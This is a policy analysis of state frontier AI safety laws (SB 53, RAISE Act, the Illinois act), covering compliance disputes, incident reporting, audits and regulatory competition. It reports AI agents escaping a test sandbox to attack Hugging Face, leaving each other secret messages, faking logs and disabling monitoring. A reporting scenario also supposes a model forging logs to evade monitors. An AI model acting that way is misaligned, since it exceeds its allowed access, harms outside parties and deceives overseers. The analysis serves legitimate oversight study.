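OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each risk, with different protections for each tier. The framework also explains how the company detects, investigates and reports critical safety incidents, secures its models, consults outside experts, and decides who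 is responsible for managing risk.

That detail made it possible to check OpenAI's conduct against its promises. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, looked for the tiers in the system cards of the major models OpenAI had released since May. It found none for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards instead used an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project says the older policy does not assess loss of control, and it accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

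OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it makes under that framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should have published a summary with the model, and if it made no such assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework.

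The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI responded that the wording of its safety policy was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026), and the Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model. Vague drafting can protect a company, because if a promise has two reasonable meanings, the company can claim to have kept it.

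So far, the developer with the more detailed framework has faced the more specific accusations. Minimum standards for the contents of a framework might solve that problem, but removing the disclosure duty would not. New York has moved toward such standards by requiring detail and giving its regulator the power to add duties. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to go further and define what counts as an adequate framework.

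Disclosure rules can also discourage testing. Large developers must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies pool anonymous findings, so that looking harder for problems does not put a company at a disadvantage.

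### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of incident reporting

Incident reporting is meant to give officials early warning of dangerous failures. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with the usual safety filters switched off. Agents running on the models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape the isolated test environment, then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

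Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had already reached a similar, though less certain, conclusion. Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require death, injury or enormous damage, none of which this attack caused.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this. They thought the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably did not apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and did not expect an attack on a real company. But the law also requires the event to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and they doubted that a breach with no injuries and limited financial harm met that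 requirement.

Later in August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence of deception was not public when Snow testified. It strengthens the case for a mandatory report, although OpenAI could still dispute that the attack showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

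Even a mandatory report might have told officials little, because the law requires little more than the date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena also object that, under the law's definition, a company doesn't have to report an incident until it has established that the incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, even though finding that out is one purpose of reporting. They would require reports of any event likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including serious security failures in which nobody was hurt.

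Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to capture every security breach at an AI developer, which is a fair description of the law. But Mission Local reports that the law also failed to cover unauthorized access to outside systems by Anthropic's and Meta's models, and a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. While the bill was pending, the company had asked Newsom to let firms comply by following federal or international frameworks instead.

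The public does not know how many incident reports, if any, California has received, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### California's suit against OpenAI

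On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state could still cite a breach of SB 53 as one ground for its claim. It could also win by proving that OpenAI's practices were unfair or deceptive.

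Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. The last two allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to follow their own frameworks. But SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the whole case, because it does not tell companies how to run tests safely.

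The older laws also offer different remedies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants. SB 53's maximum fine is 400 times that amount, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than either penalty.

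Attorney General Bonta's investigation has already produced an incident count that SB 53 did not. After he subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so the state still knows little about many of the incidents.

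*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. That seems closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident than the Hugging Face attack, since it involved models defeating their developer's oversight. Whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on whether the agents used deception and whether catastrophic risk materially increased. The public cannot find out whether the company filed a report.

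Bonta does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. After the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, his office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that, without a systematic way to check compliance, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year has largely followed that pattern. A small nonprofit found the alleged violations by reading system cards.

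### Whether audits are premature

Audits would make compliance easier to check, but the trade groups that fought the Illinois requirement argued that there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a similar problem with a proposed federal framework, noting that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate loss of control or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The proposal would leave CAISI, the federal testing center, to develop the methods later with the companies it would evaluate.

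This is a serious problem for any law that requires an outsider to judge how dangerous a model is. It matters less in Illinois, where the auditor checks whether a company did what it promised. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test before a release, and that the right executive approved the result, without knowing how good the test was. The NYU Stern Center adds that the 2028 start date gives companies and auditors time to prepare, and it expects the requirement to encourage more people to learn how to do these audits.

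But the Illinois audit will work only if the frameworks contain promises that an auditor can check. The NYU Stern Center gives the example of a company whose framework says it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could never find a breach of this commitment, because the company could ignore outside experts entirely and still comply.

Another weakness is that the developer chooses and pays its own auditor in Illinois. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients the least trouble, leaving only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to discourage companies from hiring an auditor that approves everything. The Illinois Act prohibits a developer from tying the fee to the findings, but an auditor may still go easy on a client to keep next year's contract. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" and "generally accepted auditing standards", but gives the state no general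 power to write more specific rules. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish nonbinding guidance.

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is some evidence that capable outside auditors already exist. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They were limited more by access than by skill. OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May, and they agreed not to examine its safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. A legal right to see the evidence would have helped them more than an agreed auditing standard. Still, one investigation by two specialist groups does not prove that there are enough auditors to check every large developer every year.

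### Costs, benefits and the missing comparison

The broadest objection is that disclosure takes effort without reducing risk. For the largest developers, the extra work is probably modest. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law largely mirrored existing industry practice, while the more demanding ones failed. Arnold and Llerena describe incident reporting as a basic, low-cost requirement. Duties such as regular summaries of internal risk and an anonymous channel for employees may add more work. To measure the extra work, a researcher would have to separate the hours staff spend because of the law from those they would have spent on safety documents anyway.

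It is also hard to show that SB 53 caused any benefits. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can evaluate and enforce. Major developers published similar documents before 2026, so a framework published this year does not show that the law had any effect. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, but this effect would not be visible, since a commitment kept because of the law looks the same as one the company would have kept anyway.

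European law, rather than SB 53, probably explains at least part of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company presents as a document about specific regulatory obligations. The framework uses the term "systemic risk", which comes from the European Union's AI Act, and includes harmful manipulation, which European rules cover and SB 53 does not. OpenAI's system cards also continued to follow its older Preparedness Framework, so the new obligations seem to have led OpenAI to produce another document without changing how it reports on its models.

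*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On that measure, the first year has been useful mainly for exposing gaps in the law, such as its narrow definition of an incident. The study calls for better reporting of serious incidents and a stronger system of outside evaluation. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or Cal OES, organizations that must follow or administer the law.

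A better test of SB 53 would compare each developer's framework before and after January 2026 and count the specific commitments the company added, weakened or removed. If companies that had published little began to publish more, that would suggest the law was working, especially if European rules did not also apply to them. If companies removed thresholds from detailed frameworks, critics would have good evidence that fines discourage candor. The Midas Project's review is a start, but it covers one company and can detect only failures that appear in public documents.

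## The argument that differing state laws are unworkable

A company can accept every disclosure duty in SB 53 and still object to following three slightly different versions of it. This objection, known as the patchwork argument, concerns how many governments write the rules rather than what the rules require. OpenAI (2025) made the argument in a post about its letter to Governor Newsom, warning that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. The argument has five steps:

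1. Many states are passing AI laws.
2. The laws differ in ways that matter to a company that has to follow several of them.
3. Complying with the differences is expensive.
4. The expense slows innovation or hurts small companies most.
5. Only a single national rule can remove it.

The conclusion needs all five. Most of them are more convincing for state AI laws in general than for the three frontier laws.

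### How many state laws there are

OpenAI's post referred to 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures in 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* found that state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills that year, up from 634 in 2024. But companies only have to obey bills that become law. States enacted 99 AI bills in 2024 and 144 in 2025, about 12 percent of those introduced that year.

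The number of state AI bills rose again in 2026, but states may not have passed more laws than the year before. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws by July 1, slightly behind the previous year's pace. Most legislatures have finished their sessions by that date.

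Many of the bills would not regulate AI companies. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) sorted a preliminary set of the 2025 bills by theme. The largest group, with 223 bills, dealt with AI in the public sector. Another 113 dealt with consumer protection, 91 with transparency and labeling, and 72 with child safety. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

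A tracker can also count the same proposal more than once. The RAISE Act had different bill numbers in the New York Senate and Assembly, and Hochul's rewrite required an additional bill.

Only three of the enacted laws make frontier developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and in early December 2026 only California's was in force, so no developer has yet had to comply with two of them at once. Frontier developers must also follow other state laws, such as California's AB 2013 on training data and the rules for chatbots. More than three laws therefore affect OpenAI, but far fewer than 1,208.

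### How much the frontier laws differ

Law firms that advise AI companies describe the three laws as nearly interchangeable. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the safety frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require "identical", a slight exaggeration because New York requires more detail. Crowell & Moring tells clients that the main duties in all three states are similar enough for "a single integrated program". Law firms earn money from complicated compliance work, so they have little reason to play down the differences.

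The largest differences are in audits, reporting deadlines, ownership filings and the regulator's power to add duties. The definitions differ in smaller ways. In California and New York, a developer does not "deploy" a model by sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. The Illinois General Assembly added research to that exception. A company that gave university researchers early access to a model to study its effects on users might therefore have to publish a transparency report in California and New York but not in Illinois.

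None of these differences forces a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. They add expense, but a company can comply everywhere by following the strictest version of each duty, an approach Crowell & Moring recommend for incident reports.

### One incident reported in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, when all three laws will be in force, engineers at a large frontier developer discover that a model used inside the company has forged log entries to hide its activity from the company's monitors. The forgery did not happen during a test designed to provoke deception. Nobody has been hurt, but the company concludes that the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. All three laws use the same words to define such an event as a critical safety incident.

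| | Who must receive the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 | $1 million |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | $1 million |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | $1 million |

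The company must give each state the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting systems must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company can write one account and send it to all four offices by Thursday morning, 12 days before California's deadline. All three states let it amend the report later.

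No state charges a separate fee for late reports. An attorney general would have to sue over a late report as a failure to meet the law's reporting requirements, and the penalty would depend on how serious the violation is.

The starting time is harder to settle than the deadline. Suppose the engineers find suspicious logs on Monday but do not confirm the deception until Wednesday. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which could be Monday. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, which it could argue was Wednesday. A cautious company would count from Monday in all three states.

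If the model also posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example because it had gained access to a hospital's systems, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to tell an appropriate authority. The three states use the same wording for this duty, so one call to the FBI might satisfy all of them.

Most of the work is deciding whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to make sure their procedures distinguish technical bugs from critical safety incidents. Companies would need to make that distinction under a single national law too.

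One problem with having three states involved is that officials may interpret the same words differently, even when the laws match. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. New York's regulator could decide that a similar event must be reported, and the developer might find out only when the state sued.

### Chatbots, hiring and discrimination

State rules on chatbots vary much more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026 and describes the resulting rules as "increasingly fragmented". Enforcement can differ even between similar laws, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). New York's attorney general enforces its companion chatbot rules, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California's SB 243 may let users sue, including through class actions.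 A company could therefore face a state penalty in New York and a lawsuit from users in California for the same failure.

States are also writing rules for employers that use AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that legislators have backed away from broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for biased systems, and proposed narrower ones. Narrow rules can be harder to follow all at once than matching disclosure laws. For example, a startup that sells software for screening job applications might find that one state makes employers notify applicants, another requires a test for racial bias, and a third gives rejected applicants a right to appeal. The startup would have to build something different for each rule.

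Rules like these usually depend on what a product does rather than on how much computing power its developer used, so they can affect a company with ten employees. Engine complains mainly about the "lack of consistency" among state rules and warns that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. This is a reasonable concern for startups that sell chatbots or hiring software.

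However, the federal government has not focused on the areas where state rules vary most. ABC News reports that the White House said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, which would spare many of the chatbot rules. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York frontier laws, which barely differ, could be "prime targets" for a federal challenge.

### What the differences cost

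The patchwork argument is about the cost of differences between state laws, which is only part of the cost of complying with them. If Congress required the same frameworks, reports and audits nationwide, developers would still have to pay for all of them. They would save only what they now spend on following several versions.

Companies often fail to distinguish between these two costs. In its post, OpenAI warned California against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which the company said had made housing dramatically harder to build. Because CEQA is a single law in a single state, the comparison supports an argument against burdensome regulation, not against differing state laws.

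OpenAI's more recent account of its costs has the same problem. When the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, it said that better security for training and testing had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These are the costs of keeping dangerous models under control, and OpenAI would face them under a single national law or without any law.

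Neither OpenAI's letter to Newsom nor the accompanying post estimates what inconsistent rules would cost, and there seems to be no public estimate of what the differences between the three frontier laws cost a developer. A developer could produce one by recording the hours its staff spend on state-specific filings and subtracting the hours a single national filing would take. Anyone checking the result would need to see how the developer divided the work, because it could easily count its entire safety program as a cost of state law.

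Some duplication is certain, such as the separate ownership filings and administrative charges in New York and Illinois.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that complying with each additional state's law costs a developer $2 million a year in staff time, legal advice and fees. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest subject to the main duties, two states beyond California would cost $4 million, or 0.8 percent of revenue. If all 50 states had such laws, the extra cost would be $98 million, or almost 20 percent of revenue. The true figure would be lower if states kept copying one another's laws. But on these numbers, developers seem to have more reason to worry about future state laws than about the three that exist.

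### Startups and "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz and other investors say that startups, which they call "Little Tech," suffer most from state regulation. Small companies do generally find it harder to pay lawyers and compliance staff. OpenAI made this point in its post: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

But that is a better argument against chatbot and hiring rules than against the frontier laws. The main duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies above certain computing and revenue thresholds, which can afford to comply. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

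The exemption has limits. Smaller frontier developers still have a few duties, though they face no fines for violating them. The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company may have the same duties as its parent. Developers could also pass some of their costs on to startups that pay to use their models, though costs of the size calculated above would hardly change the price.

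States could also lower the thresholds later, so that the rules applied to more companies. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring and security rules OpenAI wanted in California would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Lower state thresholds could have that effect, but a federal law with low thresholds would too.

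The claim that inconsistent state laws slow innovation is harder to test. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra during SB 53's first nine months, so the law did not stop it from releasing major models. The company paused some internal work on Astra, but that was because the model had reached one of OpenAI's own safety thresholds and needed stronger security. Still, one law's first year is weak evidence about the effect of many different laws, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have released without SB 53.

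OpenAI also argued that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if those laws slowed their American competitors. That may be true, but a Chinese company that ignored state laws would probably ignore federal ones too, so the argument applies to any American regulation, including the national standard OpenAI prefers.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI's 2025 proposal did not require Congress to act. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom on August 11 to treat frontier developers as complying with California's requirements if they either signed a comparable set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI was well placed to qualify, since it had announced the week before that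 it would sign the European code and had already committed to working with CAISI.

This proposal would have removed duplication, but Lehane asked California to recognize a company's signature without saying what would happen if the company then broke its promises. The agreements also do not cover everything in SB 53. Lehane described OpenAI's work with CAISI as evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security. Such an agreement would not, by itself, require a company to publish a safety framework, report incidents to California or protect employees who raise concerns.

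SB 53, which Newsom signed seven weeks later, takes a narrower approach:

- The Office of Emergency Services may recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
- A developer that wants to follow the federal rule instead must declare this to the office.
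- The developer then satisfies California's incident-reporting requirement for as long as it meets the federal one, even if the federal rule does not require any report to California.
- If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.

California's approach covers only incident reports, and European rules do not qualify. But it is based on what a company does rather than what it has signed. A federal agency could make the provision usable by issuing a guidance document, without waiting for Congress. The New York State Senate included a similar provision, but developers must send New York a copy of each federal report when they file it.

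### Alternatives to a national rule

States can reduce the differences between their laws without Congress by passing a model law, a common text that each legislature adopts with few changes. They did this with the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business transactions. SB 53 already works much like a model law for frontier AI. OpenAI now promotes matching state laws as a route to a national standard, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only Congress can provide one.

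Mutual recognition, in which a state accepts compliance with another state's rules as compliance with its own, would go further. For example, California could accept an incident report filed in New York, where the deadline is shorter. All three frontier laws can recognize federal rules, but none recognizes another state's.

Legislators could fix this by copying the federal provisions and extending them to other states' laws. Officials could probably make a smaller change on their own. Since all three reporting systems must collect the same four pieces of information, the agencies could adopt one form and let a developer submit it to every state at once. States would keep their power to enforce the law under either change, although each state would still need to see the reports.

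These alternatives depend on states continuing to cooperate. A legislature can amend a model law, New York's regulator can add reporting duties, and Massachusetts may go beyond all three laws by requiring outside evaluations of models. A federal floor would still allow all of this because it would set only a minimum. A federal ceiling would prevent it, but would block useful new safeguards as well as redundant paperwork.

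## Regulatory competition between states

States influence one another's laws even when Congress does nothing. Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules in response to one another's, either to attract companies or to lead. Two theories predict opposite results. In a race to the bottom, each state relaxes its rules to keep companies from moving somewhere more lenient, until every state has weaker rules than its residents want. In the California effect, a state with a large market adopts strict rules, and companies then follow them elsewhere or other governments adopt them.

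### The race to the bottom

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, imagined people choosing a town much as they would choose a product. Families that wanted good schools would move to towns that paid for them, while those that didn't would look for lower taxes. Towns would then supply what their residents wanted. The model assumes that people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. It also assumes that one town's policies neither help nor harm its neighbors.

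AI regulation violates the assumption that a state's rules don't affect its neighbors. A state that attracted a developer with lax safety rules would gain jobs and tax revenue, but most victims of an engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack would probably live elsewhere. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, notes that states tend to overprovide things whose costs they can shift to nonresidents. Competition could therefore leave every state with weaker rules than the country as a whole would choose.

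The longest-running argument about such races concerns corporate law, which governs relations between managers and shareholders. An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's corporate law applies to it wherever it operates. Most large public companies choose Delaware. Between 1966 and 2000, the state drew an average of 17 percent of its tax revenue from incorporations. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary called this a "race for the bottom", arguing that managers choose the state and that Delaware's courts favored them over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law, and that the low share price would expose its managers to a takeover. He argued that managers would choose laws shareholders liked to avoid this.

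Romano thinks the evidence mostly supports Winter, but Winter's argument doesn't apply to AI safety. Corporate law mainly affects managers and shareholders, and shareholders who dislike Delaware's rules can sell their shares, but the possible victims of an AI catastrophe have no similar way to opt out.

Scholars also disagree about whether states compete for incorporations. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that states other than Delaware barely try. Romano answered that they compete defensively, by revising their laws to keep the companies they already have. Delaware now seems to be doing the same, perhaps prompted by only a few dozen departures or the fear of more. Daily Journal's *Delaware fights to keep its corporate crown* (2026) reports that the state passed a law limiting shareholders' access to corporate records as Texas and Nevada drew companies away. Anderson (2026) reports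 in *The race for corporate America* that Texas and Nevada attracted 36 announced moves in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, while two-thirds of American companies kept their legal home in Delaware.

Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that Delaware's main competitor is the federal government, which can take over an issue if the state mishandles it. State AI laws are in a similar position, since Congress could displace all of them.

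### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2024) recounts his example of car emissions. In 1970 Congress let California set stricter limits than the national ones. In 1990 it raised the national limits to California's level, again let California set stricter ones, and allowed other states to choose either standard. In 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's new limits. California was able to lead on emissions because Congress allowed it to, and Congress could decide differently about AI.

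Strict rules can spread de jure, when other governments copy them, or de facto, when companies follow them in places that don't require it. California's Proposition 65, for example, requires warnings on products containing chemicals known to cause cancer or birth defects. Labeling everything can be cheaper for a manufacturer than sorting products by destination, so people in other states see the warnings too.

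Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how European Union rules spread in the same way. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, listed five conditions for this to happen. Frontier AI meets some of them better than others:

- The market must be too large for companies to abandon. California easily qualifies, with about 39 million people and the largest economy of any state.
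- The government must have the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) ranks California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers. But California learned of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI through subpoenas rather than SB 53's incident reports, and a $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue.
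- Politicians must want strict rules. California's were willing to pass SB 53, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the legislature removed audits from SB 53.
- The thing regulated must be unable to move out of reach. Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which can go abroad. SB 53 does well here because its duties depend on where a model's users are, at least on Crowell & Moring's reading.
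- Companies must find it difficult or expensive to follow different rules in different places, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. This varies from one duty to another.

Brookings says SB 53 effectively sets a national compliance standard, since most major AI companies operate in California. That is right about public documents such as safety frameworks, which people in every state can read and which describe how a company tests and secures a model it sells everywhere. But officials in a state without such a law don't get the confidential incident reports that companies send to California, and they can't fine anyone under SB 53.

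Before any of the three laws passed, Josephson put the chance of a de facto California effect at about 20 percent for rules based on training computation, compared with 80 percent for rules on training data. His estimate for computation rules was low because he saw little public demand for regulating large models and thought a company could separate its products by using a less-trained version of a model in one market. SB 53's passage weakens the first reason. The second matters less for SB 53 than for the rule he had in mind, since a developer has little reason to build a weaker model for California just to avoid publishing a document. His rule would have required safety features in the model itself.

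A developer could instead stay in California and avoid the duties everywhere by keeping its models below the computing threshold. Brookings notes that some observers expect companies to do this, or to arrange their business to stay under the revenue limit, which would not require leaving the state either.

### When a company follows one rule everywhere

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides a company's response to a strict rule into two decisions: whether to stay in the market that has the rule and, if it stays, whether to follow the rule everywhere or keep separate practices. The company will follow the rule everywhere if separate practices would cost more than doing more than the law requires in other places.

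Suppose one state requires an outside test before each model release and no other state does. The developer can delay the release everywhere until the test is finished and lose sales in the other states, or it can release the model elsewhere first and pay for separate engineering and customer support for two release schedules. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the choice.

| Illustrative cost per year | Short test | Long test |
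|---|---|---|
| Testing for the strict state | $4 million | $4 million |
| Over-complying: sales lost in other states | $3 million | $8 million |
| Running separate practices | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total if the developer follows the rule everywhere | $7 million | $12 million |
| Total if it keeps separate practices | $9 million | $9 million |

With a short test, the developer saves $2 million by following the strict rule everywhere, and people in other states benefit without their states passing a law. With a long test, it saves $3 million by keeping separate practices. It would leave the strict state only if its profit there, before these costs, were less than the cost of the cheaper option, which is $7 million with the short test and $9 million with the long one.

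In this example, only the less burdensome rule spreads beyond its own state. SB 53's publication duties are an extreme case of a rule that spreads, because over-complying costs almost nothing once a document is online. A ban on releasing risky models, like the one in SB 1047, would be a much harder test of the theory, because a developer that followed it everywhere could lose all the revenue from a model.

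### Threats to leave California

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. He did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that California would lose companies and their tax revenue, and that other states would take its place.

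Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based. He had a good point, which also applies to SB 53. A company can change the corporate law that governs it by reincorporating in Texas, without moving any employees, but a frontier developer that moved all its employees there would still have to follow SB 53 as long as Californians could use its models. To escape state transparency laws, it would have to cut off its customers in California, and also those in New York and Illinois once those states' laws take effect.

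A developer that left California would still be bound by SB 53, but its move could hurt the state by taking away jobs and tax revenue. The threat to leave is therefore mainly a threat to punish the state, and a governor might give in to it. But to carry it out, the developer would have to relocate or replace its staff.

No frontier developer appears to have left California because of a disclosure law. The best-documented talk of leaving was over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. In September 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California* cited a Wall Street Journal report that company leaders had considered leaving in case the state obstructed the plan. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. On October 28, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Attorney General Bonta said OpenAI had committed to staying in California. Fortune (2025) reported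 that this was one of several concessions he had secured while investigating the restructuring.

Threats to leave may still have weakened other bills. Wong (2025), in *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS*, reports that technology companies threatened that year to leave California if politicians did not back down from restrictive AI rules. Activists said the threats seemed to have worked, because some politicians weakened or dropped protections. For example, the industry fought a bill meant to make companion chatbots safer for children, and Newsom rejected it. The activists had lost these fights and may overrate the threats' effect, and the companies were also lobbying in other ways. But if the activists are right, threats alone can start a race to the bottom.

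### How the text of SB 53 spread

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53 within ten months of its signing, an example of the de jure California effect. Siegmann and Anderljung describe two routes to this effect. A government may copy a law because a well-drafted text already exists, and companies that already follow a strict rule may lobby other governments to adopt it. Governor Hochul took the first route when she replaced the RAISE Act's text. According to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, she presented the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". OpenAI's support for matching state laws fits the second route.

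Existing industry practice may explain the similarity between state laws just as well as California's example does. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments and found the same four duties in all of them: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. One of the nine was a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, before SB 53 existed. State laws may be similar partly because legislators started from what companies had already agreed to do.

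CSIS includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those with a similar structure. Michigan's HB 4668 would require third-party audits, but it was not close to passing in mid-2026. Massachusetts's S 2630 called only for developers to disclose whether they used outside auditors. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate proposed evaluations that would go much further.

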